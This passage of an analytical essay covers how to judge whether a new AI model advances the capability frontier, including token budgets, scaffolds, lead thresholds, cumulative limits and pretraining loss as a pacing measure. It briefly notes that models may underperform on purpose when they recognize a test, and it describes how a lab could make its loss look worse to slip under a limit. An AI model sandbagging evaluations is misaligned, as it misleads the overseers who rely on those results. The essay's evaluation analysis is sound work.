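|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

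The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The small gains on the two software tests don't mean that computation is unimportant there, because testers already allow a lot of it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body where most of these researchers work, reports a gain of about 25% on the same two tests from raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, however, extra tokens added almost nothing.

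Larger token budgets matter most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models' time horizon on its cybersecurity tasks, measured at an 80% success rate, is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the upward trend in time horizon over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A parity test with a tight token limit could therefore miss a real advance, because two models that perform similarly at a small budget may differ greatly at a large one.

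McFadyen and colleagues offer a way to check whether a score is still rising when the tokens run out. If $y(B)$ is the score with a budget of $B$ tokens, they calculate

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

$g$ is the number of points the model would gain from ten times the budget if it kept improving at the same rate. If a score rises from 60% to 61% as the budget doubles, $g$ is about 3.3. McFadyen and colleagues treat a value below 1 as a sign that the score has leveled off. All six models were still above that level on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, so even the scores at that large budget were lower bounds.

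Letting a model submit more than one answer also raised scores on every benchmark, by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. The benefit to a user depends on whether anyone can tell which answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further attempts added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when it wasn't. The larger gain is mostly theoretical for questions like these, because a user who could provide that feedback would already know the answer. But a programmer with a good set of automatic tests can provide it after every attempt. The smaller gain also overstates the benefit to a user, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or last one, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

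Budgets that seem very high when a model is released can soon become ordinary. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that a specialist scaffold sometimes matches the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the price.

### Light further training

Further training can make the largest difference if a model has had little of it. In a 2024 experiment, METR gave several versions of GPT-4 the same 195 tasks. The base model, which had been through only the first stage of training, succeeded at 5%. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after training it to follow instructions and use tools, succeeded at 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools and trained another model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the success rate only to 38%, and the increase was not statistically significant.

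METR had spent only a day or two getting the base model to perform, so the jump from 5% to 30% is probably larger than the real gain. The experiment is also old. But it suggests that a lab should not judge a model by tests on an unfinished version, and that outsiders may struggle to add much once the lab has trained the model well. They may do better in a narrow field the lab neglected, and anyone with enough computing power can try if the weights are downloadable.

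A model may also perform below its ability when it recognizes that it is being tested. This is one reason METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning before concluding that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

### When a later result changes the verdict

Suppose a new model scores 150 on a composite index at release, against 152 for the best earlier model. It trails by 2 points, so it doesn't appear to advance the frontier. Some months later, a new scaffold lifts its score to 155. A fair comparison uses the new scaffold for the earlier model too. If that lifts the earlier model's score to 154, the new model leads by 1 point, rather than the 3 points found by comparing 155 with the old score of 152.

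The general rule is to compare all the models using the methods known at the same date. With the same symbols as in the definition of the frontier, but with $c_u(m)$ for a model's capability using the best methods known at date $u$, the new model's lead is

$$L_u = c_u(n) - \max_{m \in S_t} c_u(m)$$

In the example it is −2 on release day and +1 later. The maximum matters because the scaffold may change which rival is best. If a third model had scored 149 at release but reached 156 with the scaffold, the new model would still be behind. A judge therefore has to rerun every model that was near the top and try more than one scaffold on each. METR's preliminary results suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 does better with one of METR's two usual scaffolds and GPT-5 with the other.

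A 1-point lead is also weak evidence. If its standard error is 2 points, there is only about a 69% chance that the new model was really ahead. The discovery may also be little help in judging who leads now. With the ECI frontier rising about 14 points a year, newer models would have reached nearly 157 four months after the release, so the old model's 155 would not be a record.

Real rankings have changed in this way, though on a small scale. *Humains-Junior* (2025) tested four models' factual accuracy on 100 questions, then repeated the test with a standard prompt that structured their reasoning. GPT-4o rose from last place (73.5%) to second (85.3%), passing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score barely changed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gained 2.6 points. The comparison was fair because all four models got the same prompt, but GPT-4o's 4-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is too small to trust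 on 100 questions.

Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) compares results on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether models can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 21 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, while the newer Sonnet 4.5 solved 17 in a general-purpose scaffold from Princeton. A table that mixed these results, without rerunning the models in the same scaffold, would have ranked the older model first. When both models used the same scaffold, Sonnet 4.5 solved 4 more tasks than Sonnet 4 in Princeton's and 7 more in Claude Code. According to TinyFish, the leaderboard's operators declared the benchmark solved after a researcher submitted a new scaffold that used Claude Code.

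Epoch AI handled a change of this kind well. It retested key models after its February 2026 upgrade to SWE-bench Verified and found that they did significantly better. Its standard chart now leaves out the earlier scores.

Changes in how models rank may be fairly rare. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks, which found that changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but left the ranking of the models stable. None of the cases above shows a model that trailed the whole field at release and later proved to have been ahead of it. Finding one would require rerunning a full set of old models, and few people have a reason to pay for that.

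### Whether the lab broke its promise

Suppose the lab in the example had promised not to release a model that advanced the frontier. It released a model that seemed to be 2 points behind but turned out to be 1 point ahead. There are three ways to judge it.

A judge could go by what the lab knew at release. By this standard the lab kept its promise, because its model scored 150 against 152 that day. The standard is easy to apply, since the evidence already exists when the model comes out and later discoveries can't change the verdict. The judge also doesn't have to blame anyone for failing to foresee an invention. But the judge would treat a lab that tested carelessly the same as one that tested thoroughly, which gives labs a reason to test less thoroughly.

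A much stricter judge could go by what the model was able to do, whether or not anyone knew, and conclude that the lab broke its promise. That fits the plain meaning of the promise, which was about the model and not the lab's beliefs. It also fits the interests of people who relied on the promise. If they worried that a stronger model would speed up a race between labs, the lab's surprise doesn't help them.

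No lab could know on release day whether it was complying, because a scaffold written by a model that doesn't exist yet might overturn the verdict years later. To be safe, a lab would have to stay far behind the frontier or release nothing. It also isn't obvious that the lab is responsible for abilities that a new scaffold brings out. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) recommends evaluating a model and its scaffold as a single unit. On that view, whoever wrote the new scaffold produced the stronger system, using the lab's model.

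The remaining option is to judge the lab by what reasonable testing would have found. If the scaffold was publicly available on release day, the lab should have tried it and would have found the problem, but if someone invented it four months later, the lab did nothing wrong. This is the best standard for deciding whether to blame a lab, but it needs a definition of reasonable testing, preferably one that the lab accepts before it trains the model.

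Davidson and colleagues argue that tests for dangerous abilities should use the best methods available. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives a procedure for finding the upper limit of what a model can do. Starace notes that METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original study of time horizons. A minimum standard for a frontier lab might be to test its model with its own best scaffold and two general ones, raise the token budget until the score levels off, and do the same for the two or three strongest rival models.

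Academic papers would be too low a standard for testing a model, because a lab that only matched the typical paper could miss a large advance. Starace reports that *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of 4,766 papers that evaluate language models, found a median gap of 10.85 ECI points between the systems the papers tested and the frontier at the time. That is about nine months of progress at the recent rate.

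A judge who uses the reasonable-testing standard should still record that the frontier moved. "The release advanced the frontier by about a point, and the lab could not have known" is a more useful verdict than "the lab kept its promise" because it records a problem the lab can still act on. If customers reach the model only through the lab's own servers, the lab can restrict its use or withdraw it. Rivals will keep what they have already learned from the model, but the lab can stop adding to the problem.

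A lab that releases a model's weights can't recall them once people have copies. It knows this at the time, and it knows that others will improve the model, so it is fair to expect more of it before release. Reasonable testing for such a release should include a forecast of what the model will be able to do after about a year of other people's work.

### Leaving a margin

A lab can allow for later discoveries by keeping its model further back than its promise strictly requires. Davidson and colleagues recommend such a "safety buffer" for dangerous abilities, so that a lab's precautions begin before its model reaches a worrying level. The buffer has to cover everything the model might gain after release if the danger level is fixed. For a promise about the frontier, a smaller buffer is enough, because rival models gain too. In the example, the new model gained 5 points and its rival gained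 2, so a margin of 3 points would have been enough. A model that scored 149 at release would have tied with the rival at 154.

The lab can't know this difference in advance, but it can estimate it from past reruns. Suppose new models have typically gained 1 point more than their rivals, which would fit AISI's finding that newer models benefit more from extra tokens. Suppose also that this difference has a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the release-day comparison has a standard error of 1.5. For 95% confidence that the model won't turn out to be ahead, the margin should be

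$$1 + 1.645\sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 5.1$$

This margin is a little over four months of progress on the ECI. Few labs that depend on sales would willingly stay that far behind, but a lab can shrink the margin by testing more thoroughly before release, so that it finds most of the improvements itself and leaves fewer for others to discover.

Another option is to make the tests easier to pass. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic counted a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered the threshold met if the model passed half the tasks. This works for measuring a model against a fixed threshold, but when a model is compared with its rivals, lowering the pass mark for all of them could shift the lead in either direction.

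A lab can also estimate later gains by extending a trend. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extrapolated time horizons six months ahead, on aggressive assumptions, to judge whether further development would be dangerous. Six months of progress on the ECI would be about 7 points. That is a large allowance for better scaffolds alone, because the trend also includes entirely new models, but it is a reasonable starting point for weights that people will be improving for years.

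The lab could test again on a schedule instead of relying on one large margin. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests that developers should forecast improvements and monitor them as they arrive. The lab might retest its model and the leading rivals every three months and whenever someone publishes a much better scaffold. This is a smaller burden than staying four months behind, but it works only if the lab has said what it will do when a retest shows a lead, and still controls the model when that happens.

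A lab that intends to release weights could therefore offer the model through its own servers first and hold back the weights until it has retested the model two or three times. The delay also creates a margin between the model and the frontier. If the frontier keeps rising at its recent rate, a model that was level with it in January will be about 7 points behind by July.

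## How large a lead must be to count

Some people said Anthropic had promised not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier. A lab that made such a promise could raise the record by half a point or by five and still argue that it had kept its word. Anyone checking the promise needs a minimum size for a meaningful advance, preferably in a unit that people who don't follow the indices can understand.

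The increment is the new model's capability minus the previous maximum. In the notation used to define the frontier,

$$\Delta = c(n) - F(S_t)$$

A measured lead is an estimate of this quantity. If the frontier normally rises by $b$ points a year, the increment is worth

$$\text{months} = \frac{12\,\Delta}{b}$$

Dividing a lead by the frontier's slope gives the time the frontier would have taken to rise that far at its usual pace. With a slope of 15 points a year, a 3-point lead equals 2.4 months of progress. If the lead could be wrong by up to 2 points in either direction, it equals between 0.8 and 4 months. If 2 points is the standard error, the 95% interval runs from about three weeks behind the old record to five and a half months ahead of it. An error in the slope usually matters less. A slope between 12 and 17 points a year would put the 3-point lead between 2.1 and 3 months.

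Using data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI reports that scores rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. A 3-point lead therefore equals 2.6 months of progress at the reasoning models' pace and six months at the earlier models' pace.

The dispute about Claude 3 can now be checked against Epoch's scores, which put Claude 3 Opus at 126.51 and the previous best model, the original GPT-4, at 126.19. At 6 points a year, the 0.32-point lead equals less than three weeks of progress, which few people would call a meaningful advance. The error ranges are also so wide that Opus may not have set a record at all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o is harder to dismiss, because it was 1.2 points, or 2.4 months of progress at the same pace.

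### Choosing the slope

Epoch AI's estimates of the slope have varied. An earlier analysis found that the frontier rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. It used data going back to December 2021, and Epoch warned that the scores from before 2023 were very uncertain. The newer analysis starts in 2023 and fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Both show the pace roughly doubling in 2024.

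Progress has not accelerated equally on every measure of capability. Epoch AI found that METR's time horizon accelerated by only 40%, and not until October 2024. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, but not in the machine-learning test WeirdML. A slope from one index should therefore be used only to convert leads on that index.

A judge also has to decide how far back to measure the trend. The recent slope is usually the better choice because it shows where the field was already heading, but it can be out of date if the pace has just changed. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Real changes may be more gradual than the single sharp break they simulated, and so take longer to detect.

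How many months a lead represents depends on the assumed pace of progress, as Anthropic's own index, the AECI, shows. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an internal model that scored 186.3, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts METR's recent trend line for the AECI at 29 points a year. At that pace, the 6.9-point gap represents just under three months of progress, but at half that pace it represents almost six. The data don't fully settle which pace is right, because dprkay found that they also fit one large jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a smaller increase in the slope.

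### Whose trend it is

One lab can also account for most of the frontier trend. OpenAI set 10 of the 13 records in Epoch's series for reasoning models, which runs from September 2024 to June 2026. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the acceleration of 2024 was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no such acceleration that year, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. On this account, each lab sped up once, and Anthropic then caught up with OpenAI and replaced it as the lab setting the trend.

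Epoch's scores allow a rough check. The rates below come from drawing a straight line between the first and last model in each row.

| Lab | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini (Sept. 2024) | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sept. 2025) | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sept. 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22 |

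The timing fits nostalgebraist's account, but the rates of improvement fit less well, since OpenAI's rose far more than twofold and started well below Anthropic's. However, GPT-4's score is very uncertain. If its true score were at the bottom of Epoch's range, OpenAI's early rate would have been about 7 points a year.

People disagree more about why Anthropic sped up. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale training of reasoning models gave Anthropic the same boost it had given OpenAI a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's view that most of the speedup probably comes from AI doing AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but also thinks that other factors probably influenced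 the change in late 2025. Each explanation could therefore be right about a different part of the period.

METR's estimate of the acceleration also falls from 1.9 times the earlier pace to 1.4 times when it includes every developer's models. The drop could mean that Anthropic had partly been catching up, but METR offers other explanations, including that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low.

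To measure a lead, a judge needs to know whose models produced the slope, but not why a lab sped up. Suppose a promise allows leads of up to three months, which is 3.5 points at 14 points a year. If the lab then doubles the pace of the frontier by itself, three months becomes 7 points, so the lab gets a larger allowance by doing what it promised not to do. To prevent this, the judge can calculate the slope from rivals' models released before the promise and keep it fixed for a stated period. Rivals may also have sped up in response to the lab, but the slope can't show whether they did.

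### Four possible thresholds

The simplest rule counts any record as an advance. It requires no estimate of the rate of progress and avoids arguments over the word "meaningfully", but it also counts records set by luck. GPT-5 Pro raised the ECI record by 0.29 points, which is about a week of progress. Claude Fable 5 trailed GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.29 points in one edition of the index and led it by 0.77 in the September edition. Under this rule, the change between editions would have been enough to turn a promise by Anthropic not to advance the frontier from kept to broken.

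A second rule counts a record only if its margin is larger than the test's measurement error. This protects a lab from being blamed for noise, but if the test is noisy enough, almost no lead would count, and if it is very precise, even a lead of two days would.

A judge could instead set a fixed number of months, such as three. This comes closest to what people seem to mean by "meaningfully", although any particular number is a judgment about how much extra speed is tolerable. The error still matters when a result falls near the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar problem with a different threshold. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Because the estimate was so close to the threshold,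 "about 2" would have been more informative than "below 2". A judge who uses a threshold in months should therefore state in advance whether close results will be decided in favor of the lab or its critics.

The last option is to count only gains above the expected trend. Claude Fable 5.2 is a good test. Epoch's September trend line, extended to the model's release on November 9, predicts a record of about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored 174, about 6 points above the line and at the upper edge of the interval. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but caution that it is only one data point. Epoch's switch to a Bayesian method in the meantime probably explains little of the jump.

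This rule measures whether a model beats the expected trend, not whether it leads. GPT-5.3 Codex set a record in February 2026 while scoring almost a point below the trend line. A lab could set every record for years without breaking the rule if it kept to the expected pace. A model can also beat the trend without setting a record. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 scored about a point above the trend of the company's earlier models on the AECI, but Claude Mythos Preview had already scored higher.

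### Many small records

Suppose a lab releases a model every month for a year, each one beats the previous record by 2 points, and rivals set no records. The frontier has been rising 14 points a year, and each lead has a standard error of 1.5 points.

| A release counts as an advance if it | Does a 2-point record count? |
|---|---|
| beats the old record at all | Yes |
| beats it by more than the error (2.9 points) | No |
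| adds at least three months (3.5 points) | No |
| adds at least 2 points more than the trend predicts since the last record | No, it adds 0.8 more |

Only the first rule counts this lab as having meaningfully advanced the frontier, and that rule would also count labs that were merely lucky. Under the other three, the lab can truthfully say after each release that it has not meaningfully advanced the frontier. Yet over the year it raises the frontier by 24 points, which would take more than 20 months at the usual rate of progress.

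Actual progress followed much the same pattern, except that several labs contributed. After o1, the next 11 ECI records each added 3.2 points or less, so none would have counted under a three-month rule. Together they added 19.8 points, or 17 months of progress. OpenAI had made no promise to hold back, but it set eight of those records and would have stayed within the three-month rule each time.

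A cumulative limit closes this gap. The judge adds up the increments from all of the lab's records over a period, usually the previous 12 months:

$$C = \sum_{i} \left[c(n_i) - F(S_{t_i})\right]$$

Here $n_1, n_2, \dots$ are the lab's record-setting models, and $t_i$ is the moment before the release of $n_i$. With a limit of 6 points a year, or about five months of progress, the lab in the example reaches the limit with its third release and exceeds it with its fourth.

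When one lab sets every record, its leads add up to the last model's score minus the original record. Each score in between counts once as the new record and once as the old one, so it cancels along with its error. If the difference between the last score and the original record has a standard error of 2 points, the 24-point total has a 95% interval of about 20 to 28 points, even though none of the monthly leads was distinguishable from zero.

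The sum also works when several labs take turns setting records. In the 12 months ending with the release of GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the ECI frontier rose 14.7 points. OpenAI's records account for 11.9 of those points and Google's Gemini 3 Pro for the other 2.8. In this case the scores don't all cancel, and some records will be due to luck, so the judge should ask the index's operator for an error range on each lab's total.

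Another way to set a cumulative limit is to compare the lab's best model with the best model from any other lab. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out, it was 3.2 points above the old record, which OpenAI also held, but 5.8 points, or about five months of progress, above Claude Opus 4.7, the best model from another lab. This version is simpler and prevents a lab from pulling far ahead in small steps. But two labs could keep overtaking each other by 2 points without either getting far ahead. A limit on the sum would restrict both labs, so a careful promise would include both limits.

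### Whether every point is worth the same

The main objection to this approach is that it treats all index points as equal, when equal steps on an index need not be equally dangerous or useful. Epoch AI acknowledges that the things people care about may not rise linearly with the ECI. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a 5-point gain could take a model from two-hour to four-hour tasks, or from 20-hour to 40-hour tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Opus 4.5, and METR's time horizon estimate rose from almost 5 hours to about 12, a larger gain in hours than all earlier progress combined.

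Usefulness may rise more slowly than this suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons predicted from ECI scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio were constant, a given ECI gain would still multiply real horizons by the predicted factor, but Naam also found that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. The companies' own work is messier than METR's tasks, so the two kinds of horizon may not measure the same thing. Still, a judge can't assume that a 5-point gain doubles the length of the tasks a model can do in an office.

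The best reply is that converting a lead to months removes much of the problem. Suppose people care about some smooth function $g$ of capability $c$, such as the time horizon in hours. A small lead $\Delta$ raises $g$ by about $g'(c)\,\Delta$, and a year of ordinary progress $b$ raises it by about $g'(c)\,b$. Dividing the first by the second cancels $g'(c)$, so the lead is the same number of months whether it is measured in $g$ or in capability.

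For example, if every 5 points doubles the time horizon, a 1-point lead adds 18 minutes to a two-hour horizon and three hours to a 20-hour one. A month of ordinary progress adds 21 minutes to the first and three and a half hours to the second. In both cases, the lead equals about 0.85 months of ordinary progress, close to the 0.86 months calculated directly from the index.

The reply works only for small leads and smooth changes. It fails if a model crosses a threshold that matters in itself, such as being able to carry out a cyberattack without help. It also doesn't show that a month of progress is equally dangerous at every level. If danger rises in proportion to the time horizon in hours, a three-month lead is ten times as serious at 20 hours as at two. A limit in months is therefore better suited to a promise about pace than to one about danger, which needs separate limits on specific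 abilities or an allowance that shrinks as models improve.

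## Checking the index against pretraining loss

Every index depends on someone's choice of benchmarks, and the best models eventually score too close to the maximum for those benchmarks to tell them apart. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed tracking progress with pretraining loss instead, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

### What loss measures

Labs train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later, when the model attempts tasks such as science problems and programming, and training reinforces whatever worked. Testers measure loss on the base model, before RL begins, so RL doesn't affect the measurement.

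Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Testers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do this for every token in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss on a text of $N$ tokens is

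$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss, so loss is also called log-perplexity. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.99 means a perplexity of about 2.7, so on average GPT-3.5 was as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely ones.

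Loss does not saturate early because it depends on how much probability the model gives the correct token. Most benchmarks give full marks for a correct answer even if the model was nearly guessing, whereas raising the probability of the correct token from 90% to 99% cuts that token's contribution to the loss from 0.11 to 0.01. The lowest achievable loss is above zero, since no model can be certain what a programmer will type next, but nobody knows its value.

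### OpenAI's curve and its proposal

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 onward. It describes pretraining as building a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can store it in less space. At a loss of 0.99, a token takes about 1.43 bits, and at 0.76 it takes about 1.10. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. If so, a drop in loss could be a sign of abilities that no benchmark yet measures.

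He proposes that labs agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

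Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Losses are hard to compare across labs, are detached from tests that people can act on, leave out progress after pretraining, and have an unknown floor.

The unknown floor makes it hard to judge how significant a drop in loss is. If the floor is 0.6, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removed almost half of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.3, the same drop removed only a quarter. Another serious problem is that loss is detached from practical tests. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

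### The acceleration of 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed OpenAI's pretraining loss curve for METR, using 13 models tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. Two straight lines fitted to the data show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

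Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR estimates the ratio at between four and ten, depending on how METR fits the trend. Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a matching break.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once in a base model known as Spud, around March 2026. Some of the figures fit this account. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.91 to 0.76, an average of 0.04 a year. If the company had only postponed its progress, this average would predict future progress better than the recent rate.

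The choice of rate greatly affects any forecast. By November OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months if its loss fell by 0.156 a year, but would need almost ten months if it fell by 0.04 a year.

The curve could also be misleading in places. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's reported 0.904 would then understate its improvement over GPT-4, and the later acceleration would look too large. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little held-out text to test on. Mowshowitz still doubts that the bend is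 an artifact.

Anthropic's losses provide another check. Kaplan (2026) published them on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and then to 0.225 for its best internal model in November 2026. The average decline was 0.018 a year in the first period and 0.031 in the second, about 1.7 times as fast, though the break between these periods comes a year earlier than METR's. METR also found Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

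### Equal losses, unequal models

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit. His main evidence is a set of models that have nearly equal losses but differ in ability. The table gives their losses and scores on Anthropic's internal index, both as reported by 机器之心, alongside Epoch AI's public ECI scores.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's ECI |
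|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct. 2024), or "3.6" | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

The same pattern appears in the public scores, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by only 0.002, about one month of progress at OpenAI's old rate, while the ECI rose by 18 points, more than 15 months of progress at the reasoning models' pace.

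Kaplan attributes gains like these to large-scale RL. OpenAI used RL to train reasoning models such as o1 and o3. A longer chain of reasoning doesn't lower a base model's loss. The equal losses don't distinguish RL from other improvements made after pretraining, but they suggest that better next-token prediction wasn't the cause.

GPT-4.5 is the most awkward case for a loss limit. It predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's index. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound, but not an upper bound, on what a model can do.

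Loss is still somewhat useful, and it seems to track capability better when models have had similar training after pretraining. For example, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both lacked o1's kind of reasoning, and GPT-4.5 had a lower loss and scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's index.

METR suggests a related reason why improvement in loss sped up in 2026 while improvement in the indices did not. Models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while barely changing loss. Models can use many tokens in both the ECI and the MCI. OpenAI may therefore have advanced mainly through better use of tokens in some years and better pretraining in others, while the index rose fairly steadily. Techkoll notes that METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a research note that received less review than its reports.

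### Why loss can't show which lab leads

The pretraining losses of Claude 1 (0.313 in 2023) and GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761 in late 2026) aren't comparable, because each lab used its own text and its own units. Comparing them directly would put Anthropic's first model far ahead of one of the best models in the world.

Part of the problem is that labs divide text into tokens differently. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 900 on the same file. If one lab divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token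 are 0.90 and 0.69. If a common limit required labs to stop training once loss per token fell to 0.80, only the second lab would have to stop.

Testers can easily fix this part by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, which gives both models the same result. OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim that such an adjustment wouldn't be hard and that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal.

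The labs would also need to test their models on the same text, which would have to be new to all the models. Code from OpenAI's codebase may resemble its models' training data, which would give them an advantage. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make a shared dataset fairly easily. But even a perfect comparison of losses would show only which lab had the better base model, and o3 would still rank behind GPT-4.5.

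### How a lab could make its loss look worse

A lab subject to a limit would want its loss to be high, unlike a lab that wants to advertise a lead. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says a lab could raise its loss by changing how it reduces the size of training steps near the end of pretraining, training the model partly on goals other than predicting the next token, or leaving the model unfamiliar with the test text's format. RL could then produce a finished model just as good as before, and since customers don't buy a model for its loss, the lab wouldn't lose any.

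Kaplan argues that an index is harder to push down, since a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie. This slightly overstates the difficulty, because a lab can also test carelessly or leave out the benchmarks its model wins. But anyone can rerun benchmarks on a released model, while outsiders usually can't get the base model behind it to check its pretraining loss.

In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is infinite when the probability is zero. A milder version would be harder to notice. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, but its developer trains it to assign a probability of one in a million to a rare kind of token that makes up 0.5% of the test. Each of those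 tokens would then have a loss of 13.8, raising the reported loss to about 0.77, slightly worse than GPT-6.2 Astra's.

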